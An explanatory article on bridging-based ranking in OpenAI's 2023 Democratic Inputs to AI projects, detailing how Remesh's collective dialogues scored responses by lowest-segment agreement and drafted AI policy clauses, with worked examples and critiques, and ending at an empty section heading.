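# Bridging-based ranking in the Remesh collective dialogues and Energize AI's Aligned platform

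## The 2023 grant projects and the idea of bridging

Bridging-based ranking is a method for picking a short list out of many proposals. It ranks each proposal by its approval across groups that usually disagree, whereas an ordinary poll ranks it by total approval. Civic discussion forums and social media companies used the method first. In 2023, two teams applied it to the question of what rules AI systems such as ChatGPT should follow. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, funded both experiments.

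OpenAI's nonprofit arm funded the projects through a grant program, Democratic Inputs to AI, which it opened on 25 May 2023. The launch post, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. It suggested questions that need more than a yes or no answer, such as when an assistant may give medical, financial or legal advice. Each team had to build a working prototype, involve at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source license. OpenAI said it cared more about better methods than about the specific answers, and did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

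OpenAI also listed the factors it would weigh in reviewing applications. Under "Empowerment of Minority Opinions", it asked for ways to give smaller groups influence over matters of significant concern to them. A ranking that rewards broad acceptance may not be able to do this, and much of the argument about bridging depends on whether it can.

Nearly 1,000 applications arrived from 113 countries, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten teams. The teams presented their prototypes at a Demo Day in September 2023. OpenAI described the program in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program*, published on 16 January 2024, and announced a new "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for feeding public input into its models. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had gathered views from over 1,000 people worldwide and had changed its Model Spec,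 the document that sets out how its models should behave, in response to some of those views. It deferred some other proposals and decided against others.

### The two teams

The Collective Dialogues team consisted of Andrew Konya, chief scientist of the company Remesh, and two peace researchers, Lisa Schirch and Colin Irwin. Remesh runs a platform for collective dialogues, in which a moderator puts open questions to a large group online, and the participants answer in text and vote on one another's answers. The United Nations has used the platform in peacebuilding since 2020. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) set out to turn such answers into short policies that reflect what an informed public wants. They produced three, on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccine information.

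The team chose vaccines as a stress test. On the Demo Day recording, OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), it reports at least 70% support in every part of the population it measured, but acknowledges that this may only mean it had picked a topic on which the political parties did not differ much.

The other team, Energize AI, consisted of Ethan Shaotran, Ido Pesok and Sam Jones. It built Aligned, a website where users write and rate guidelines, which are proposed rules for AI behavior. OpenAI describes the task as developing guidelines with live, large-scale participation and a "community notes" algorithm, the method the social network X uses to decide which user-written notes to show under misleading posts. The team intended to produce a standing list of guidelines, which it called a constitution. The team's paper, *Aligned* (Shaotran, Pesok and colleagues, 2023), reports a first version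 with 30 guidelines from tests with 680 participants. It presents the platform as a public alternative to the input that AI labs often gather in private.

### Too many proposals to vote on

When participants write the proposals themselves, there are too many for everyone to vote on. Each run of the Collective Dialogues process drew more than 1,500 people, who wrote around 5,000 responses and cast nearly 100,000 votes, or only about 65 votes per person. In one of the vaccine dialogues, 273 people answered a question about how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when doctors disagree. If each had voted on everyone else's response, that question alone would have required about 74,000 votes, and a Remesh dialogue typically has around ten such questions. Each participant therefore votes on a small sample of the responses, and the organizers need a rule for choosing a short list.

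The votes go into a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells start out empty, and Remesh fills them with a model's predictions of how each person would have voted, a step known as vote inference. The invented matrix below is complete and small enough to check by hand.

| Participant | Age band | A: Refuse medical questions | B: Link to sources | C: Answer every medical question |
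| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Under 35 | agree | agree | disagree |
| 2 | Under 35 | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 3 | 35 and over | agree | agree | disagree |
| 4 | 35 and over | agree | agree | disagree |
| 5 | 35 and over | agree | disagree | disagree |
| 6 | Under 35 | disagree | agree | agree |
| 7 | 35 and over | disagree | disagree | agree |
| Agreement share | | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |

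The agreement share is the fraction of people who agree with a statement, either among everyone (as in the bottom row) or within a group. A group can be a segment, which the organizers define in advance by a demographic answer (here the age band), or an opinion group, which software forms afterwards by clustering participants who vote alike. In the table, participants 1 to 5 form one opinion group because they all agree with A and disagree with C. Participants 6 and 7 form a second because they voted the other way on both.

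A plain approval count puts A first. But everyone in the larger opinion group approved A and no one in the smaller group did, so its lead depends on how many people from each group happened to take part. Three of the five people in the larger group approved B, as did one of the two in the smaller group. If the groups had been equal in size and voted in the same proportions, B would have won with 55% to A's 50%.

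In practice, the people who take part are rarely a representative sample. Konya and colleagues balanced their sample against the US census, but only 7% of participants were Hispanic, compared with 19% of the population, and too many were excited about the future of AI. Some of the other grant teams also found that people they recruited online leaned optimistic about AI, according to OpenAI. A plain count reproduces these imbalances in the result. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) faced a greater problem in a later Remesh project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn anyone away, so they needed a rule that gave the larger side no advantage from its size.

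Two responses can also tie in a plain count while appealing to different people. In the vaccine dialogue, two responses each had 55% agreement overall. One was to give people all the available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency. It had 46% agreement in the youngest age band and 63% in the oldest. The other was to explain that there is a debate and lay out the arguments. It had 55% or 56% agreement in every age band. Each band had only about 80 to 110 people, so a gap of a few points means little, but the 17-point gap is harder to dismiss.

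A plain count is still defensible, because if five people in seven want A, a rule that prefers B overrides the five for the sake of the two. Konya and colleagues accept that bridging does not help when no consensus exists and somebody must still decide, and they suggest a simple approval count as one alternative.

### Where the idea came from

Most social media feeds use engagement-based ranking, which favors the posts most likely to draw clicks, comments and shares, and so tends to reward provocation. In *Bridging-Based Ranking*, the technology researcher Aviv Ovadya (2022) proposed rewarding posts that reduce division instead. He later advised the Collective Dialogues team and is an author of its report.

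Working versions of the idea existed before the paper, including one in 2012 on YourView, an Australian forum for debating policy. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes how YourView gave every participant a credibility score, which rose mainly when their comments on an issue won support from people who disagreed with them about that issue. YourView published two figures for each proposal, the raw percentage in favor and a "Public Wisdom" percentage that gave the most weight to participants with the highest credibility scores.

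Polis, an open-source discussion tool, developed its own version of bridging. It clusters participants into opinion groups and highlights the statements that get support in all of them. Taiwan used it in consultations on digital policy, including ridesharing regulation. Twitter's Birdwatch, now Community Notes on X, lets volunteers write notes on misleading posts and displays a note only if raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since tried the same approach, according to *Peace in the digital age*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP.

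OpenAI named Polis and Community Notes as inspirations in its launch post. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* that Colin Megill, a co-founder of Polis, was advising the company. A third grant team, Recursive Public, ran its consultations on Polis.

### The goal and its stand-in

Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal of bridging as "an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides", which allows productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. They call a system bridging to the extent that it causes this increase. They do not want everyone to hold the same opinions, and they regard some conflict as valuable.

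Platforms can't observe mutual understanding while ranking items, so designers need a proxy they can compute from votes. The usual choice is what Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, where an item scores well if people who normally disagree with one another approve of it. A statement can win a majority without diverse approval if its supporters already tend to agree with one another.

Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Structure of Bridging* that nobody has yet defined bridging with full rigor. They separate the intuition into approval and pluralism. Other things equal, an item is more bridging if more people approve of it. Pluralism is greater when those approvers disagree more among themselves about other items. In the table, A has five approvers and B has four, but A's approvers all vote the same way on C, while B's do not. A bridging rule has to trade approval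 off against pluralism, and the rules in use do this differently.

Approval across diverse groups can rise without any gain in understanding. Ovadya and Thorburn give the example of puppy videos, which people on all sides enjoy but which do nothing for political discourse. Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found a related effect in *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, using data on 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A naive bridging rule improved the quality of the top-ranked websites, but it could also push down links about controversial subjects.

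The grant projects had some protection against this, at least on Remesh, where every response in a ranking answers the same question, so changing the subject doesn't help a response rank higher. Bland answers can still do well. One clause that emerged from the Collective Dialogues process averaged 85% support and said roughly that the policy should be updated regularly as new issues arise. This is sensible, but it doesn't resolve any questions about medicine, war or vaccines.

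A more serious worry is that people on the political left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority, in which case a statement expressing it would win diverse approval. Ovadya and Thorburn conclude that some uses of bridging need further constraints. They call diverse approval a promising signal, but say that designers must mitigate its downsides and that evidence for its validity is limited.

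Measuring diverse approval also requires deciding which people usually disagree. Aligned follows Community Notes in using no fixed groups. Instead, a model learns an axis of disagreement from the votes and places each participant and guideline along it. Polis uses opinion groups. The Collective Dialogues team used segments and scored each response by its approval in the segment that liked it least.

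The choice of groups can decide the outcome. Statement A looks uncontroversial when participants are grouped by age, since two of the three younger participants and three of the four older ones favor it. But when they are grouped by opinion, all five people in one group favor it and neither of the two in the other does. Blair and colleagues criticize both Remesh and Polis for relying on a single way of grouping participants, which may miss important divides. On Remesh, the organizers choose the groups before anyone votes, so the score will not reflect a disagreement that cuts across all their demographic categories.

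## How Remesh ranks responses by the least supportive group

A Remesh dialogue begins with demographic questions, and the answers place each participant in several segments. For example, a religious woman of 30 belongs to the segments for the youngest age band, religious participants and women. A response's score is the share of participants who agree with it in the least supportive segment. Most of the votes used to calculate that share are predictions, so the score depends partly on how accurate the predictions are.

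### One round of a collective dialogue

Konya and colleagues held three dialogues for each policy and ranked responses from the first, which had 250 to 300 participants recruited through Prolific, a service that finds people for paid online studies. The facilitators prepared a discussion guide, a planned sequence of messages, polls and open questions. Participants answered demographic questions, then learned what to expect and received material about AI assistants and the issue at hand. Everyone got the same material, which the team lists as a limitation because people arrive knowing very different amounts. In the first open questions, participants shared experiences and weighed tradeoffs. They were then asked what the policy should be, and the team ranked their answers to these last questions.

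After answering an open question, participants vote on other people's responses in two ways. In an agreement vote, they see one response and mark whether they agree with it. In a pair choice, they see two responses and pick the one they prefer. They have to pick one even if they dislike both, so a pair choice shows which response a person prefers but not whether they accept either.

According to its help page *How many votes were cast on an each response?*, Remesh expects each participant to complete 15 to 20 voting exercises in a two-minute live question and 10 in the self-paced version. The two minutes include the time for writing a response, which leaves a few seconds per vote.

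In a live dialogue, everyone answers at the same time. Each participant then sees what share of the group agreed with their response, along with a varied selection of up to ten other responses, which Remesh calls Highlights. These are chosen so that each participant is likely to find one they strongly agree with. The moderator also sees the agreement in every segment and can add a question if something unexpected comes up. In a self-paced dialogue, participants don't see the group's results and vote only on responses from people who came before them, so late responses get few votes and the last one gets none.

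Konya and colleagues also looked for signs that taking part changes people's minds. Before and after the first two dialogues, they asked participants whether the public has insights that could help guide how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share saying yes rose every time. This is modest evidence, because the question was about confidence in the public, not views on medicine, war or vaccines, and people who have just contributed their opinions may well value such contributions more.

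### Filling in the missing votes

Another help page, Remesh's *Percent Agree*, explains how the votes become an agreement share. A response gets a utility score above zero for each participant who agrees with it and below zero for each who disagrees. Pair choices move the scores up or down. A model then fills in scores for the responses each participant never saw. The agreement share is the number of people for whom the response scores above zero, divided by the number who answered the question.

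*Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment* (Konya, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) introduced STUMP, a model for this task that combines a language model with a latent factor model. A latent factor model gives every participant and every response a short list of numbers, learned from the votes, and predicts agreement when the two lists fit together. On its own, it cannot produce a list for a response that nobody has voted on. The language model turns the text of each response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar texts getting similar numbers. STUMP learns from the votes how to convert an embedding into a short list, so it can use the wording of a response to produce its list even when the response has no votes.

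Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, give the core of the model as a formula. With p for a participant and i for a response, it is:

probability that p agrees with i = σ(u_p · Wᵀe_i)

Here e_i is the embedding of the response, W is the learned conversion, and u_p is the participant's short list. The dot multiplies the two short lists entry by entry and adds the results. The logistic function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and a sum of zero gives one half.

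Suppose the short lists have two entries and a participant's list is (1, 0.5). For a response with the list (1.2, −0.4), the sum is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, which gives a 73% chance of agreement. For a response with the list (−0.6, 0.2), the sum is −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, which gives a 38% chance. If the platform then counts every sum above zero as agreement, it treats the participant as fully agreeing with the first response and fully disagreeing with the second.

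This rounding can distort a segment's share. If the model gave each of 80 people a 55% chance of agreeing, rounding would count all 80 as agreeing, although the expected number is 44. The distortion is smaller when most of the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, because rounding then changes them little.

The 2022 paper by Konya and colleagues reports that inference needs the same number of votes from each person even as the numbers of people and responses grow. This is useful because, when everyone writes one response, the number of cells in the vote matrix grows with the square of the number of participants. If the 273 people who answered the vaccine question each completed 15 exercises, they would produce one vote for every 18 cells. With 1,000 people, they would produce one for every 67.

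### How accurate the predictions are

According to Lequeu and colleagues, the same paper found no gain in accuracy beyond five votes or choices per participant, so Remesh's 10 to 20 exercises would be more than enough by that measure. Accuracy here is the share of individual votes that a model predicts correctly, whereas a bridging score depends on the share of each group that agrees. Lequeu and colleagues give an invented case in which a model predicts 75% of the test votes correctly but cuts a popular proposal's approval from 80% to 40%. This can happen when most of the errors run in the same direction.

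They tested several models, including STUMP, on 14 sets of votes from Remesh, Polis and the French platform Make. Three came from Remesh dialogues on campus protests, the right to assemble and US foreign policy. Each of these had just over 300 participants, about as many as the first dialogues in the OpenAI project. Agree and disagree votes covered only 1.9% of the possible pairs of participant and response, or about six votes per response.

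With so few votes, a segment's figure comes almost entirely from predictions. A segment with 30% of the participants would cast about two of the six votes on a response. The OpenAI dialogues may have had more data, since their totals come to about 20 votes per response, including pair choices. Even then, a segment of that size would cast only about six.

The researchers trained each model on 70% of the votes, tuned it on another 15% and tested it on the rest. STUMP was slightly less accurate than the best model at predicting individual votes, but it distorted the overall picture of opinion much less, and the researchers judged it the best compromise. They still concluded that no model was good enough for democratic use.

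One check is whether the agreement share after inference is plausible given the votes people actually cast. For each response, the researchers computed a 95% confidence interval from the real votes and checked whether the new share fell inside it. No model's shares did so for more than 95% of the responses in any dataset. Even perfect predictions would fall inside the intervals only about 95% of the time, so this result may be better than it sounds. However, the intervals are very wide when there are few votes. If four out of six people agree, the interval runs from 30% to 90%, so a share outside it is far off.

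The other measure, consensus distortion, compares predicted and actual agreement within each demographic group and records the largest gap for each response. The best model's average was 21.7 percentage points. If errors of that size affected whole segments, they would be larger than most of the differences between responses. But the figure probably overstates the problem for Remesh. Responses in the Remesh data have about six votes each, so a 15% test set contains roughly one vote per response, which gives errors little chance to partly cancel out as they would across a segment of 100 people. The researchers also left out the pair choices and a part of STUMP that adapts it to the topic of each dialogue, so the version that Remesh runs may do better.

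More votes per person reduced consensus distortion, even though the 2022 paper had found no improvement in individual accuracy beyond five votes. Organizers who plan to rank by segment therefore have a reason to ask each person for more than five.

Inference errors can raise a bridging score as well as lower it. Suppose 90% of one segment and 10% of another agree with a response. A model with little data on either segment may predict 50% for both, which raises the lowest share from 10% to 50%. Lequeu and colleagues point out that an ordinary fairness check could miss this, because the model's errors are equally large for both segments.

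Another objection, which better accuracy would not remove, is that inference attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. One could reply that the alternatives at this scale are to discard most responses unread or to rely on the handful of votes each one received. Lequeu and colleagues accept inference as a complement to participation but not as a substitute for it. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) question the further step of calling the winning statements representative, arguing that a statement can count as bridging under such rules without representing the group as a whole.

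### The lowest segment sets the score

With the matrix complete, the ranking itself takes one line. Let a_ij be the share of segment j that agrees with response i. If there are N segments, the score of response i is its lowest-segment agreement:

b_i = min(a_i1, a_i2, ..., a_iN)

Konya and colleagues call this "max-min bridging agreement" because the top-ranked response is the one with the highest minimum agreement across segments. They used segments for age, gender, religion, race and political party. The minimum is taken across all of these, so a response with high agreement among Democrats, Independents and Republicans can still score low if agreement is low in one age band.

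The team's published figures for the vaccine question illustrate the rule. All five responses below had 55% agreement overall. The last two columns give the lowest share and the gap between it and the highest.

| Response (shortened) | Youngest (82 people) | Middle (107) | Oldest (84) | Religious (152) | Not religious (121) | Men (135) | Women (136) | Lowest | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
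| Give all available information and refer people to the CDC | 46% | 56% | 63% | 55% | 55% | 53% | 58% | 46% | 17 |
| Rely heavily on sources like the CDC and WHO | 54% | 55% | 57% | 61% | 49% | 53% | 58% | 49% | 12 |
| Say that there is a debate and set out the arguments | 55% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 51% | 56% | 55% | 51% | 8 |
| Steer clear of the topic | 55% | 52% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 59% | 51% | 51% | 8 |
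| Nobody should take the vaccine until there are proper human studies | 57% | 57% | 51% | 57% | 53% | 57% | 54% | 51% | 6 |

The rule ranks setting out the arguments above referring people to the CDC, as one might hope from a method meant to find common ground. But avoiding the subject gets the same score as setting out the arguments, and so does a demand for human studies that does not say what the AI should do. Lowest-segment agreement measures only how evenly people accept a response, so whether the response is true or useful has to be judged in later steps.

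It is also odd that responses pointing in such different directions have such similar support in every segment. People may agree with several of them, or the model may have had too few votes to tell the segments apart, and we can't tell which from the shares alone. The team drafted its policies from the highest-scoring responses, so these may not have been used. In one of the team's examples, the response behind a draft clause had 60% agreement in its least supportive segment. Adding race and party, which the table leaves out, could lower the scores but not raise them, because each score is the minimum across segments.

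Konya and colleagues compare their score to the max-min welfare function associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which rates a social arrangement by how well it treats the worst-off. They describe their version as using population groups in place of individuals. As a result, if 70% of the least supportive segment agrees with a response, the score doesn't reflect how badly the proposal would treat the other 30%. It also doesn't capture degrees of welfare, because an agreement vote records only whether a person agrees.

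The least supportive segment also doesn't have to be disadvantaged in any other respect. In the table, it is the youngest participants for one response, the nonreligious for another and the oldest for a third. Rawls's concern for the worst-off can justify giving extra weight to people who have less, but giving it to whoever likes a proposal least requires a different argument, such as that a policy needs acceptance on all sides to last.

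To show what the score selects, the team plotted the responses to one question by overall agreement and by polarization, which it defined as the gap in agreement between the most and least supportive segments. The responses with the highest scores had high overall agreement and low polarization. The team says that choosing responses by their agreement in the least supportive segment is roughly the same as looking for that combination.

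This is because the lowest share equals the highest share minus the gap, so a response scores well when its most supportive segment likes it a lot and its least supportive segment is not far behind. The match is only rough because overall agreement also depends on the sizes of the segments. For example, if one segment makes up 90% of a population and another 10%, two responses with 70% overall agreement and a 20-point gap would sit at the same point on the plot but could have different scores. If the small segment is less supportive, its share is 52% and the large segment's is 72%, so the score is 52%. If the large segment is less supportive, its share is 68% and the small segment's is 88%, so the score is 68%.

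### How chance pulls the minimum down

Even without inference, ranking by the lowest share is noisy. Suppose ten segments have 25 people each, chosen independently, and the true level of agreement with a response is 70% in every segment. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's share and the true one, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 25), or about 9 points. The score keeps only the lowest of the ten sample shares, which would be about 56% on average. A response with equal support everywhere would therefore look as though one group had reservations.

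The drop depends on the number of segments and the number of people in each. The lowest share would average about 65% with two segments of 25 people and about 63% with ten segments of 100. Scores from dialogues with different numbers of segments are therefore hard to compare, and an organizer who adds another demographic question will tend to lower every score even if the new groups don't differ in opinion.

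Chance lowers the observed minimum of some responses more than others, which can change the ranking. Suppose a rival response has 80% support in nine segments and 60% in the tenth. By the team's criterion it is worse than the response with 70% support in every segment, because its true minimum is 60%. Yet with 25 people per segment, its observed minimum averages about 58%, against 56% for the more even response. Any of the even response's ten segments could come out lowest by chance, while the rival's lowest is usually its 60% segment. With 100 people per segment, the averages are about 60% for the rival and 63% for the even response, which restores the correct order.

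Unlike in this calculation, segments in a real dialogue overlap, so their errors are not independent. A participant who agrees with a response raises the share in their age band, religious category and gender at the same time. Chance therefore lowers the minimum less across seven overlapping segments than it would across seven groups of different people. Segments also vary in size, and estimates for the smallest are the noisiest. Black participants made up 15% of the team's samples, or about 40 people in a dialogue of 270. At 70% agreement, the standard error for that group would be about 7 points, even if all of them had voted.

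Most participants would not have voted on any given response, and using a model to predict their votes also changes the error. Because the model uses what it learns from some participants to predict others, its estimates may vary less than a raw count of two or three votes would, but its errors can become systematic. If the model misinterprets the wording of a response, it may shift the shares of many segments together, and adding participants will not necessarily correct this. The usual formula for the standard error accounts for none of these effects.

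*Faster Peace via Inclusivity* (Bilich, Masood and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier Remesh project with the United Nations. That project attached a confidence level to each result, based on an estimate of how uncertain the model was about its predictions. Lowest-segment agreement doesn't include a confidence level, so a share of 60% counts the same whether it is based on many votes or almost none.

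Konya and colleagues set a minimum of 100 people per segment only for the final evaluation, in which about 1,000 new participants voted on the finished policy. The ranking came from the much smaller first dialogue, where the difference between scores of 46% and 51% could easily be chance. Noise at this stage matters more for which ideas went into the policy than for the policy's measured support, because a later vote can reveal a bad clause but cannot bring back a good response that the ranking missed.

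By 2025 the method's developers, Konya and colleagues, had acknowledged this risk in their account of the Israeli-Palestinian project. When there are many demographic groups, they write, the rule can exclude a statement that bridges the divide that matters just because the model predicts, perhaps wrongly, low agreement in one subgroup. They therefore added a second set of candidates, selected with a version of the Community Notes method, and kept any statement that passed either test. After editing, every participant voted on every remaining statement. The final count used only these votes, and again took the minimum agreement across groups, this time the three sides in the dialogue.

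### Between the average and the minimum

Even with perfect data, the plain minimum discards most of the information in the votes. In an appendix to the 2023 report, Konya and colleagues concede that it captures a narrow notion of consensus, ignores the sizes of the segments, and is "fully dominated by the least agreeable segment". If a response has 90% support in one segment and 50% in another, its score is 50%, the same as if both segments were at 50%. Persuading everyone in the first segment would not raise the score. A later section covers whether this gives small segments too much power to block a proposal.

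*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) makes a similar criticism of max-min rules in general, which is that one badly placed group can force an algorithm to give up overall quality to protect the worst case. The paper measures how many people in each political group are left without a selected opinion they approve of, then takes the median across the groups, which a single extreme group cannot easily shift. However, the median can look good even when a large share of one group is left without such an opinion.

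Konya and colleagues propose a weighted average that can behave like a plain average, like the minimum, or like something in between. Segment j gets the weight

w_ij = e^(α(b_i − a_ij)) s_j^β

where s_j is its share of the population. The score R_i of response i is the sum of w_ij × a_ij over all the segments, divided by the sum of the weights.

β controls how much a segment's population affects its weight. At β = 1 the weight is proportional to population, and at β = 0 population has no effect. At β = 1/2 the weight follows the square root of population, so a segment four times as large gets twice the weight. α controls how much extra weight goes to less supportive segments. For the least supportive segment, a_ij equals b_i, so the exponential factor is e^0 = 1. When α is above zero, the exponent is negative for every other segment, and this factor shrinks as agreement rises.

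For example, a response might have 90% agreement in a segment that makes up 80% of the population and 50% agreement in the remaining 20%. At α = 0 and β = 1, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, which is the overall agreement share. At α = 5 and β = 0, the more supportive segment's weight is e^(5 × (0.5 − 0.9)) = e^(−2), or about 0.14, and the other segment's weight is 1. The score is then (0.14 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.14, or about 0.55. The table shows the results for these and some other settings.

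| α | β | What it amounts to | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Overall agreement | 0.82 |
| 0 | 1/2 | Agreement weighted by the square root of population | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0 | Simple average of the two segments | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1/2 | Soft minimum with square-root weights | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0 | Soft minimum with equal weights | 0.55 |
| Grows without limit | 0 | Lowest-segment agreement | 0.50 |

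A response with 60% agreement in both segments would score 0.60 at every setting. It ranks above the first response under the plain minimum but scores well below it on overall agreement. With the formula, it ranks higher once α exceeds about 2.7 if the segments count equally (β = 0), or about 6.2 if they count by population (β = 1). The formula lets an organizer limit how much overall support to give up for the sake of the less supportive segment, whereas the plain minimum sets no limit.

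A soft minimum is also less sensitive to chance because it draws on every segment, so one unlucky sample lowers the score less. In the earlier example of ten segments with 25 people and 70% true agreement in each, the observed score at α = 5 and β = 0 would average about 66%, compared with 56% for the plain minimum. But when segments have equal weights, an organizer who divides age into five bands and gender into two gives age more of the total weight, and could change the ranking just by splitting a band in half.

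The formula also does not specify which segments to use. Konya and colleagues note that it would work equally well with opinion groups found by clustering. They leave the settings open and expect the right choice to vary with the situation. For instance, the minimum ignores population size. This is a weakness if the aim is to reflect what the US public wants, but it was the reason for using the minimum across Israelis and Palestinians.

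## From ranked responses to AI policy clauses

Konya and colleagues gave the responses that scored best on lowest-segment agreement to OpenAI's GPT-4, which drafted policy clauses from them. Facilitators chose among the drafts. Experts and a second group of participants suggested changes, and about 1,000 people voted on the result. These steps added material that the ranking had not selected, so it is hard to tell how much of the final support came from bridging.

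### Drafting and scoring the clauses

For each policy question from the first dialogue, GPT-4 summarized the ideas in the top-ranked responses. It then received a second prompt containing the summary, the responses and two examples of good clauses, with an instruction to write more. One example was about giving accurate, well-sourced information, and the other was about helping people engage with political topics without persuading them. Many of the final clauses concern sources and balance. Participants raised both subjects themselves, but the examples supplied content as well as style, so the prompt may have made these subjects more prominent.

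The software next matched each clause with the response that best justified it. GPT-4 rated the entailment, meaning how strongly the response implies the clause, on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying this rating by the response's lowest-segment agreement gave the justification score:

justification score = entailment × lowest-segment agreement

In the paper's example, the response was that when users clearly intend to make a health decision using vaccine information, the AI should give them information from reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. In the segment that agreed least, 60% agreed with this response. The matching clause was that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. GPT-4 rated the entailment at 0.8, so the justification score was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The clause dropped the condition about the user's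 intent and the advice to see a professional. It also added the links and the peer-reviewed studies, which the 60% figure doesn't cover.

The score ranks drafts but doesn't estimate how many people would support them. A clause that copied a response with 48% agreement word for word would score 0.48. Entailment also tends to favor vague drafts over precise ones. A request for the AI to link to the CDC fully implies that it should give sources, but the reverse isn't true. Because only the best-matching response counts, a clause that twenty responses support scores no higher than a clause with one good match.

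The pipeline typically produced 30 to 40 clauses. The facilitators read them in order of justification, each with its matching response, and picked 7 to 15 that were diverse, coherent and well supported. Some selection was necessary because the ranking scores each response separately, so the top ten could all make the same point. But it meant that the facilitators discarded at least half of the drafts by hand. They also wrote the questions, chose the educational material and decided which edits to accept. Konya and colleagues list the facilitators' influence among the limitations of the process and warn that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the result.

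### Revisions by experts and the public

The team found its experts through personal contacts. They included doctors and medical researchers, AI policy experts, UN staff, and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan dialogues on vaccines.

An early draft of the medical policy required the AI to offer options based on research from "trusted sources", without defining the term. The doctors who reviewed the draft proposed a hierarchy of sources, which the team added as a clause. Medical society guidelines come first, followed by meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), single randomized controlled studies, observational studies and, last, doctors' opinions.

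In the final vote, 64% of participants supported this clause, the second-lowest figure among the medical policy's 11 clauses. A broader clause on trusted sources in the vaccine policy included the same hierarchy and got 73%. The doctors had still fixed a real defect, because an AI can't apply a rule about trusted sources unless it is told which sources to trust. Most participants probably had little basis for comparing observational studies with randomized ones. The clause therefore did better on quality than on representativeness, the team's terms for the two aims of the process.

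In a second dialogue, another 250 to 300 people then read the revised policy and said whether they supported each section, what concerned them and what would improve it. The facilitators could then reword a clause to address opponents' concerns, whereas the ranking could only move a response up or down. Participants also gave reasons for and against the policy. The team collected the most widely accepted reasons into a "citizens' statement", which people in the final vote read alongside the policy.

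### The three US policies

Konya and colleagues ran the whole process three times with US participants, taking about two weeks each time. The costs below cover only recruiting participants, who earned $12 to $15 an hour, and not the time of the facilitators and experts.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccine information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People recruited | 1,500 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
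| Recruitment cost | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |
| Clauses | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Support in the least supportive segment | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Democrats | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| Independents | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Republicans | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Support for single clauses | 63–81% | 76–94% | 64–95% |

In the stress test, every policy won at least 72% support in each party. The vaccine policy had the widest party gap, at 15 points, compared with 6 and 8 for the other two. The least supportive segment differed by policy. For medical advice, women, nonreligious people, Black participants and people with no more than a high school education tied for lowest at 70%. For wars and conflicts, it was religious people who were not Christian, and for vaccines it was Republicans.

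These votes are much firmer evidence than the scores in the first dialogue. People voted on the finished text, so nobody had to predict their answers. But a segment of 100, the smallest size allowed, has a margin of error of about 9 points at 70% support, so the differences between the lowest segments mean little.

A vote on a whole policy can hide doubts about its parts. In the vaccine policy, 95% supported having the AI admit that it is not human and can't reliably give personal medical advice, and 94% supported having it suggest a medical professional. The least popular clause, with 64% support, was that the AI should present a range of evidence without claiming a definitive answer when there is no medical consensus. Responses on this question in the first dialogue had varied widely, from referring people to the CDC to avoiding the subject. The paper gives support by segment only for whole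 policies, so the 64% clause may have had much less support in some groups.

Some of the popular clauses, though, would stop an assistant from doing things that some users want. In the policy on wars and conflicts, 91% supported a ban on generating material that imitates credible news, evidence or statements by world leaders, and 88% supported refusing to write persuasive arguments that justify violence, even when a user asks for arguments on both sides.

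The team also asked people whether they supported the overall policy before and after they rated its clauses. Support rose every time, which Konya and colleagues treat as basic evidence that people update their views during the process. Reading the clauses closely may well have persuaded some people, while others may have felt they could hardly reject the policy after approving most of its clauses. In the plan for the final dialogue, the overall vote comes after the clause votes, so the published totals probably come from the second vote, when support was higher.

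GPT-4 also separately compared every clause with every provision of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts. It labeled 13% of the pairs consistent for medical advice, 27% for wars and conflicts, and 15% for vaccines, and the rest neutral. The high share of neutral pairs is unsurprising, since a clause about first aid has no bearing on most human rights. The absence of conflicts is harder to interpret, because Article 19 of the Declaration protects the freedom to seek and receive information, while the policy on conflicts requires the AI to avoid information from social media and political sources and to keep descriptions of atrocities abstract. These limits are defensible, but a stricter reviewer than GPT-4 might have flagged them for discussion.

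### How much of the support came from bridging?

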